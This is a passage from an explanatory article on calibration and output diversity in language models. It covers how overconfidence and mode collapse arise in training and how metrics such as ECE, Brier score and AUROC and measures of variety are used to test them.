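# Calibration and output diversity in language models: whether their failures share a cause, and how they are tested

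## What are the four failures, and what would a common cause mean?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a request and then draws one reply according to those probabilities. Calibration and output diversity are properties of these probabilities. Loosely, a model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with something outside the model, such as how often its answers are right. Its output is diverse when repeating the same request produces many acceptable answers. Current models fall short in four ways. They express more confidence than their accuracy warrants, repeat one answer when many would be acceptable, fail to produce answers in the proportions a user asks for, and incorrectly predict which tasks they can complete. Since all four failures concern the same probabilities, they may share a cause. Whether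 they do depends a lot on what "one cause" means.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt *x* and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer *y*, made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, is the product of the steps:

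p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The model therefore assigns a probability to each wording of an answer, not to the answer itself. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which share a meaning but each have their own probability. The probability of the meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it.

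Sampling means drawing a token, appending it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature, written τ, divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the total is one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 moves them to 84% and 16%, and 2 moves them to 60% and 40%. Close to zero, the likelier token is almost always chosen. Raising the temperature increases variety but also produces more nonsense. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, examined 14 models and found acceptable and unacceptable tokens mixed together far down the ranking, so much of the probability that a higher temperature moves to lower-ranked tokens goes to unacceptable ones.

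Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over the possible outcomes, and its exponential gives an effective number of outcomes. A fair coin has 2 effective outcomes, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has about 1.84, and one that always lands heads has 1.

### Where the probabilities come from

In pre-training, a network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. If 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with one word and 30% with another, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 70% and 30%, so pre-training rewards a model for reproducing the proportions of its data. The result is called a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole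 process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. These models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted toward code, mathematics and question answering, and finally on long documents.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

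Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it uses three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it applies only to the tokens of the assistant's answer, as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) records for a small OLMo 2 model. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the one that people, or another model, preferred. It can do so through a separate model that predicts the preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or directly from the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An instruction-tuned model has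 usually gone through more than one of these methods, and Olmo 3's main versions go through all three in this order.

Lambert describes fine-tuning on examples as an update to each token and preference training as an update to whole responses, which teaches the model what a better response looks like. Example answers occur in proportions that a model can match, even if most requests come with only one example, but a reward for the better answer contains no such proportions. Unless preference training adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model or a bonus for variety, nothing in it preserves the probability of a second acceptable answer.

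### Four small cases

Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The 90% could be a number the model writes (stated confidence), the probability it assigns to the answer (answer likelihood), or the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning (sampling-based confidence). These measures can differ for the same question.

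In the second case, which is real, Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the prompt "Name a random city in the world", using its default settings. The vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", whether or not the model had access to the user's earlier chats. This is usually called mode collapse.

Suppose a user asks for one flip of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the model answers "heads" whenever anyone makes this request. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can describe the target probabilities of a coin or a die and still produce heavily biased flips and rolls, so the failure need not come from ignorance of the odds. Unlike the city example, this request fixes the right proportions. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, accordingly treat coverage of the acceptable answers and agreement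 with a target distribution as two different goals. A model that called heads half the time would be more varied than the coin but still wrong. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds both this over-dispersion and the opposite error, depending on the model and the dataset.

The fourth failure is that models misjudge their chance of success before they attempt a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of paid contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if its program worked and lost a dollar if it did not. The experimenters chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of success. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew in advance which tasks it would complete would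 earn an average of fifty cents per contract offered. Every model they tested overestimated its chances, but the decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates, so the fault lies in the estimates.

Two of these failures cannot be seen in a single reply. Valparaíso is a valid answer to a request for a random city, and heads is the most common result of a 70/30 coin. A trivia answer or an accepted contract at least provides a claim to compare with an outcome, although it takes many such comparisons to show that the confidence is too high. For the city and the coin, someone has to repeat the same request in separate conversations, so that the model has only its probabilities to draw on each time. Within one conversation, it can see its earlier replies and can avoid a city it has already named or even out a run of heads. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in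 *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, draw a thousand independent replies to each of their numerical requests, and they cite evidence that models deviate further from a target under independent requests. They also note that an external random number generator would solve the problem for the coin but not for the city, because nobody can list the valid outputs in advance.

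### What "calibration" refers to

Papers on these failures use "calibration" for at least three different comparisons, so some findings seem to agree or disagree only because the papers use the same word.

The most common comparison is between a model's confidence and its correctness. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model should be right on 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) calls this the frequency sense and uses "calibration" to mean whether a model's confidence ranks the items it gets right above the items it gets wrong. That property is better called discrimination. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them has perfect confidence calibration but no discrimination.

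Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how well the model's output matches a requested distribution, explicitly not uncertainty about what is true. In this sense, the coin that always lands heads is miscalibrated even though no reply contains a false statement. "Distribution matching" is a less ambiguous name for this.

A third comparison involves neither correctness nor a request. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated when

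H(p̂) = L(p* ‖ p̂)

Here H(p̂) is the entropy of the text the model generates, and L(p* ‖ p̂) is its log loss, the average −ln probability it gives to human-written text. The model should have the same average log loss on its own text as on human text. Too much entropy goes with incoherent text and too little with repetitive text. Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models rises as a passage gets longer. Instruction tuning and lower temperature both reduced entropy and raised the log loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy.

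Distinguishing the senses of calibration resolves at least one apparent contradiction. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should give a base model good confidence calibration, because a model that was 70% confident but 60% accurate could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. Baldelli and colleagues hold that pre-training offers no incentive for calibrated output probabilities. Both can be right, because ordinary text is full of questions followed by answers, so overconfidence about answers raises the training loss. Such text presumably contains few requests for a weighted coin flip followed by outcomes in the stated proportions.

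The ambiguity can also make a common cause look established when it is not. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call calibration the bottleneck for diversity. By calibration they mean that acceptable tokens outrank unacceptable ones and that probability spreads evenly over the acceptable ones. A model that always says "Valparaíso" is then miscalibrated almost by definition, which implies nothing about its confidence on trivia. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise defines miscalibration as a gap between how often two of the model's answers match and how often two draws from the target population do. Both definitions are useful, but neither connects diversity to confidence.

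### Four claims about a common cause

To say that the failures share a cause may be to assert any of the following:

1. Same stage: the failures arise, or grow much worse, at the same stage of training.
2. Same mechanism: one mathematical change to the model's probabilities produces them all.
3. Co-variation: models that show one failure badly also show the others badly.
4. Shared repair: training that removes one failure reduces the others without aiming at them.

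If the same-stage claim is true, all four failures should worsen at the same point in a model's training. One can test this by measuring them on copies of a single model saved at successive points in training. Olmo 3 allows such a test because its makers released copies from every stage.

The same-mechanism claim predicts that the size of each failure can be computed from the size of one change. The obvious candidate for that change is sharpening, a shift of probability from less likely answers to the most likely one. Suppose that a base model matches its targets perfectly and that post-training cubes the probability of every whole answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A trivia answer that had 70% against a single rival now has 93%, but it is still right 70% of the time. The 70/30 coin likewise comes up heads 93% of the time. Four cities at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% become 64%, 27%,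 8% and 1%, and the effective number of cities falls from 3.6 to 2.4. One operation therefore produces three of the failures, at least where confidence means answer likelihood or sampling-based confidence.

Sharpening explains the fourth failure less easily. Cubing the probabilities and renormalizing them raises a 70% chance that a model accepts a contract to 93%, and lowers a 30% chance to 7%. This makes the model's decisions more extreme but not systematically more optimistic, whereas Barkan and colleagues found optimistic errors in every model. Sharpening has the same difficulty explaining confidence that a model writes out as a number. Anyone who defends it as the single mechanism needs to explain where the optimism comes from.

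Co-variation predicts that the failures will be positively correlated across many models, and that the correlations will remain after controls. Moran and Whiting collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models and tested whether the more confident of two models on an item was also the one that succeeded. They found a slight relation, but it disappeared after they controlled for some models performing better overall. A lack of correlation is also hard to interpret, because if every developer sharpened its models to the same degree, one mechanism could affect all of them without producing any differences to correlate.

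If the failures share a repair, fixing one should also reduce the others, so the experiment has to train on one failure and test on another. Connecting a model to a random number generator would fix its coin flips but leave every probability in the model unchanged, so we would learn nothing if the other failures persisted. Sorensen and colleagues tried broader retraining. They compiled more than 90 tasks with varied answers, trained base models on some of them, and measured coverage, distribution matching and confidence calibration on the rest. Training data that broad may fix several unrelated problems at once, so improvement on all three measures wouldn't establish a common cause. And because this training starts from the base model and replaces ordinary post-training, the resulting models may outperform instruction-tuned ones only because they skipped the training that did the damage.

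The same-stage claim is by far the weakest of the four, and it can be true when the others are false. A stage of training uses a large mixture of data, and different parts of it could cause different failures. In supervised fine-tuning, example answers in a confident tone might raise stated confidence, a single example per request might narrow the range of answers, and examples in which the assistant always attempts the task might teach it to accept everything. The failures would then not vary together across models whose developers mixed the data differently, and rewriting the confident examples would fix only the stated confidence. Comparing a base model only with its instruction-tuned counterpart makes it even easier for unrelated failures to appear to share a stage, because any failure the base model lacks is attributed to post-training as a whole.

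Two failures could also share a mechanism and appear at different stages of training, because the timing of even one failure may depend on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of methods with different data. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during preference training. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% and 23% at the same stages. The comparison is imperfect because the second version began its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned copy of the first.

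## How is a model's confidence checked against its accuracy?

Checking a model's confidence against its accuracy requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether that answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already provide the judgment, through an answer key, a unit test or a known final result. Confidence is harder to measure, because there are at least three methods and they can give very different scores for the same answer.

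### Three sources of confidence

Answer likelihood is computed from the model's token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, an experimenter takes the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescales them to sum to one. For a longer answer of n tokens, the experimenter either multiplies the token probabilities to get p(y | x) or takes their geometric mean, p(y | x)^(1/n), which removes the penalty for length. If an answer has five tokens at 80% each, the product is 33% and the geometric mean is 80%, so this choice alone can make a model look underconfident or overconfident. In a common variant, the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". All of these methods need the token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold or provide only for the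 top few tokens.

Written reasoning can also make the probability of a model's answer a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to compare answer likelihood with stated confidence, but they also asked their models to reason before answering. Once the reasoning contains a phrase such as "the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, so its probability reflects how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

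Stated confidence is a number that the model writes on request. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prompts models for a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 defined as a random guess among four options. This method works on any model that accepts text, and users can see the number. However, the number depends on the wording of the prompt and tends to be coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of those from models trained to reason at length.

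Sampling-based confidence is measured by how often a model's answers to the same question agree, so the model doesn't have to state a number. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 answers to each question, had a language model group them by meaning, and discarded refusals. If 12 of the 16 agree, the confidence in that answer is 75%. The method estimates the sum over wordings that Nakkiran and colleagues describe, and takes 16 times as much compute as a single answer. It assumes that a model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty. This assumption is fragile because the temperature setting changes how much the answers vary without changing the model's knowledge. Matta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which tends to make the answers agree more often than they would at 1. Sampling-based confidence also depends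 on output diversity by definition, since a model that gives the same answer 16 times has a confidence of 100%, whatever the reason for the repetition.

### Four scores and a worked example

Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

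ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is their accuracy and conf_b is their average confidence. The root-mean-square (RMS) form squares the gaps before averaging them:

RMS calibration error = √[ Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² ]

RMS calibration error gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does, because it squares them. If a model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 30 percentage points on a tenth of its answers and matches it on the rest, its ECE is 0.03 and its RMS error is 0.095. Neither measure shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers who want to know this also report average confidence minus accuracy.

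The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model assigns it probability p. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and lower is better. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term reflects the uncertainty that remains even when p equals q.

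AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ × Pr(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so subtracting 20 points from every score leaves it unchanged.

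Now take a model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and consider three ways it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 questions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 questions | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% on 60 questions (57 right), 32.5% on 40 (13 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.86 |

If the model always states 90%, its Brier score is the average of 0.1² for each of the 70 right answers and 0.9² for each of the 30 wrong ones, which is 0.25. Stating 70% instead removes the calibration error and lowers the score by 0.04, the square of the 0.20 gap. The remaining 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, and no single stated confidence can reduce it. Splitting the questions into a confident group with 57 of 60 right and a doubtful group with 13 of 40 right, and stating each group's accuracy, lowers the score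 to about 0.12. A user can also use the split to decide which answers to check, which a constant 70% doesn't allow.

Real models sometimes produce the degenerate case. When Matta and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, on 200 factual questions, its stated confidence had an RMS calibration error of exactly zero. Their other figures for the model imply that it got every answer wrong and stated zero confidence each time.

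### What current models score

For Confidence Bench, the first author wrote 200 four-option questions without help from a language model and kept them private so that no developer could train on them. Fifty questions involve tracking objects through a physical scene, fifty require arithmetic in several steps, fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and fifty ask for a fact that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and stated a probability with each answer. A refusal counted as a random guess at 25% confidence, so a model could not improve its score by declining hard questions. One volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

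The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the Brier score each participant would have earned by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
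| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and states 25%, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration. The comparison is misleading because a perfectly calibrated model that gets 70% right and always states 70% would score 0.21, which is also worse than the guesser. Compared with the last column, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same as they would have by repeating one average figure 200 times, and Claude Opus 4.1 did somewhat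 better.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, only when scores are left unrounded. Their scores varied from run to run by 0.006 and 0.012, so the two are tied. Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude gained more from varying its confidence. The volunteer gained even more from doing so, but one person with a search engine is weak evidence of how people in general compare with models.

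Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in this test. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was most overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions.

The same models look far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, from which the organizers compute a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, lists errors from 20 to 89 percentage points. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies several of the leaderboard's rows from a May 2026 copy, and a February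 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies two more. The last column below is the error that a model of the same accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% certainty.

| Model (developer) | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59.4 |
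| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning (Anthropic) | 34.4% | 46 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6% | 49 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 75.6 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 91.7 |

When the exam came out, every model tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80. Errors have fallen since, partly because accuracy has risen. If a model always reported 100% confidence, raising its accuracy from 8% to 46% would cut its error from 92 to 54. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is close to this extreme. But models with similar accuracy can have very different errors. Another entry on the September leaderboard has almost the same accuracy as Gemini, 46.5%, and an error of only 20, while two entries near 20% accuracy have errors of 34 and 72.

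Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 have much larger calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than on Confidence Bench, and the different formulas can't explain the gap. The square of the RMS calibration error cannot exceed the Brier score, however the answers are binned. Given the two models' Brier scores on Confidence Bench, their RMS errors there are at most 0.32, compared with 0.51 for Gemini and 0.46 for Claude on Humanity's Last Exam.

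### Hard questions, easy questions and the choice of test

Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is well calibrated depends on the set of questions used to test it. Matta and colleagues argue that calibration always belongs to a model together with a question set, and that a model with perfect calibration on the whole set can be badly calibrated on part of it. Their proof uses the questions that the model got wrong, where accuracy is zero and any confidence above zero is too high. This gives the objection only limited support, because any forecaster that isn't omniscient would fail a test assembled after seeing its mistakes. The objection is stronger when the parts can be identified in advance, by topic or by difficulty.

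Humanity's Last Exam falls between these cases. Its calibration errors are real measurements of how models do on the exam, but they overstate how overconfident the models would be on unfiltered questions. The organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better than chance. Later models probably make some of the same errors. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate measured overconfidence, because a correct answer given with 95% confidence then counts as a confident error. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the organizers partly replicated the finding.

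In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tried to vary difficulty without choosing questions because models got them wrong. They gave six question sets to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%, but they were not overconfident on every set. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence was 71% and its accuracy was 45%. It was underconfident on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, with 83% confidence and 99% accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on how many hard sets the experimenters include.

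These sets differ in much besides difficulty, so the group built another, called LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. It states the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached. The model estimates the age at death and gives its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables then supply the exact chance of success. For an estimate k, a radius r, a minimum age a and a sex s, it is

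p(k, r | a, s) = Σ Sᵢ(a, s) × qᵢ(s), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age. The researchers can thus compare each stated confidence with a known probability, and they don't need to wait for anyone to die. They also know how hard each question is, because the tables show the best chance that any estimate could achieve.

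With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2% and had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and had a 92.0% chance. Their confidence rose with their accuracy, but by less. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. This would produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even without any bias toward optimism.

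A single average can hide overconfidence on hard questions. Suppose a model always states 70% confidence and gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 25 of 50 hard ones. Its ECE is zero, although it is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. To reveal these errors, researchers can report confidence minus accuracy at each level of difficulty, or fit a line through those gaps, as Michael and colleagues did. The slope of their line is 0 if a model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy when questions get harder, and about 1 if its confidence stays the same. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 49.8% confidence on average and had a success rate of 54.0%, which suggests mild underconfidence, but its slope of 0.327 shows that its confidence fell less than its accuracy as questions got harder.

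The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average slope was 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the chat models, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. Some of them may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of the table values in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from GPT-o3. But it found such signs in only one answer from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model with a slope of 0.180, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The chat models also included older and smaller systems, so it is hard to attribute the difference to reasoning itself. Confidence Bench makes a cleaner comparison, testing GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, but its result is weaker. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then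 worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one, and all three scores were within two standard deviations of each other.

### Bins and incoherent confidence

ECE also depends on where the bins fall. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on 50 questions and gets 40 right, then states 80% on another 50 and gets 30 right. Ten equal-width bins separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.20. Two equal-width bins put all 100 answers together, and the ECE is zero because average confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

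Narrow bins can exaggerate miscalibration, because chance alone creates gaps when each bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE would be about 0.07, or somewhat lower if the answers clustered near certainty. The best models on Confidence Bench have ECEs of 0.067 and 0.069 on 200 questions, so their true calibration error could be close to zero, and small differences between their scores are weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

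The Brier score avoids the problem because it has no bins, but it combines calibration with accuracy and discrimination. To measure calibration alone, one can replace the bins with a smooth curve, in which each answer counts toward the estimate at nearby confidence levels. On Confidence Bench, this smoothed error is 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a much larger gap than the one between their ordinary ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086.

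Confidence can match accuracy on average and still make no sense as a set of probabilities. Matta and colleagues tested for this on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. Their clearest test relies on the fact that only one of several incompatible answers can be right, so the model's confidences in them should not add up to more than 100%. They collected the different answers the model gave to the same question over 16 attempts and added up its confidence in each. For stated confidence, the total missed 100% by about 505 percentage points on average, roughly equivalent to the model being nearly certain of six different answers. The true-or-false variant of answer likelihood missed by 413 points. Sampling-based confidence passes automatically, because shares of the same 16 answers always add up to 100%.

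Their best-known figure comes from a different test, on questions that need two steps. The group supplied the correct answer to the first step and asked only for the second, which should be easier. Sampling-based confidence nevertheless fell on 31% of the questions. A consistent forecaster can also produce such a fall, although Matta and colleagues count every one as a violation of the laws of probability. For example, suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where a certain painter was born. A model that wrongly believes the painter was French may be 95% sure of Paris, but only 60% sure of the capital once it is told that the country was Burkina Faso. The 31% therefore mixes incoherence with ordinary mistakes about the first step, in unknown proportions. A companion test that multiplies the confidences of the two steps has the same weakness. Stated confidence fell on only 4.9%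 of questions when the first answer was supplied, but mainly because it was near 100% throughout and had little room to fall.

On 1,500 short factual questions, the RMS calibration error for this one model was 0.778 with stated confidence, 0.700 with the true-or-false variant and 0.251 with sampling. The AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.559, 0.596 and 0.825. Each source of confidence therefore has to be tested separately. Sampling-based confidence did best on both measures, but it shifted by an average of 16 points when the experimenters paraphrased a question, which should not have affected it.

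How much incoherence matters depends on the use. Matta and colleagues argue that incoherent confidences are unfit for decisions such as when a system should abstain or hand a question to a stronger model. Good discrimination is enough for choosing which answers a person should check first. Coherence is necessary when a system combines confidences, for instance to estimate whether a plan with several uncertain steps will succeed. Tests of such a system should also check whether confidences in rival answers sum to at most one and whether they stay about the same after a paraphrase.

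### Reporting calibration with every benchmark

Few developers report any of these scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They cite one exception, OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4, which documented the effect of preference training on calibration. Even Humanity's Last Exam, whose organizers stress calibration, ranks models by accuracy, and its September leaderboard gives no calibration-error figure for Sonnet 5.5, a new Anthropic model.

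They propose that every benchmark result should include a calibration score and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw in method, like leaving out basic training settings. This would take little extra work wherever answers are already marked right or wrong. But the choice of score matters more than they suggest. If leaderboards added only ECE, a developer could score well on it by training a model to state its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Reporting the Brier score and AUROC as well would expose this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores the actual confidence values, but it is still worth reporting alongside other scores.

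The proposal covers only tasks with a checkable answer. A request for a poem, a plan or a random city has many acceptable replies, so an experimenter has no single correct answer whose probability can be measured. If few of 16 replies agree, that may reflect healthy variety rather than uncertainty.

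## How is loss of variety in a model's answers measured?

Experimenters measure variety without an answer key, by repeating a request in separate conversations and comparing the replies with one another. The result depends on what they count as a difference. Two replies can express the same idea in different words, or use mostly the same words to recommend different things. The same set can therefore be varied on one measure and repetitive on another.

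### From shared words to shared meaning

The simplest measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-word sequences in the replies divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Suppose a model writes three metaphors: "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a fire". They contain nine word pairs, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/9, or about 0.56. If the model instead writes "Time is a river", "The years flow past like water" and "Hours stream by us", no pair repeats and distinct-2 rises to 1, even though all three replies express the same idea. Distinct-n also tends to fall as replies get longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur.

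Self-BLEU has the same weakness. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each reply against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means little variety of wording.

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For k replies with vectors v₁ to vₖ, the average similarity is

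S = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

and 1 − S is the average embedding distance.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, compared measures of variety on texts by human writers. Each writer composed five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should separate the varied sets from the paraphrased ones. On a collection of about 3,000 sets, distinct-n got 51% right, no better than guessing, while an embedding measure got between 76% and 85%, depending on the kind of text. On a larger collection, distinct-n got about 74%. In the smaller collection, the correlation between distinct-n and the labels is almost exactly zero for every kind of text. This suggests that whoever assembled it deliberately removed differences in wording between the varied and paraphrased sets, so 51%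 is probably a worst case for distinct-n.

### Counting answers

Average similarity doesn't tell a user how many different answers a model gives. To find that, one can group the replies by meaning, as for sampling-based confidence, and count the groups. Suppose a model names a city 100 times. It names one city 80 times and four others 5 times each. There are five distinct answers, but a user will nearly always get the same one. The effective number of answers takes this into account:

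H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 4 × 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.78

e^H ≈ 2.2

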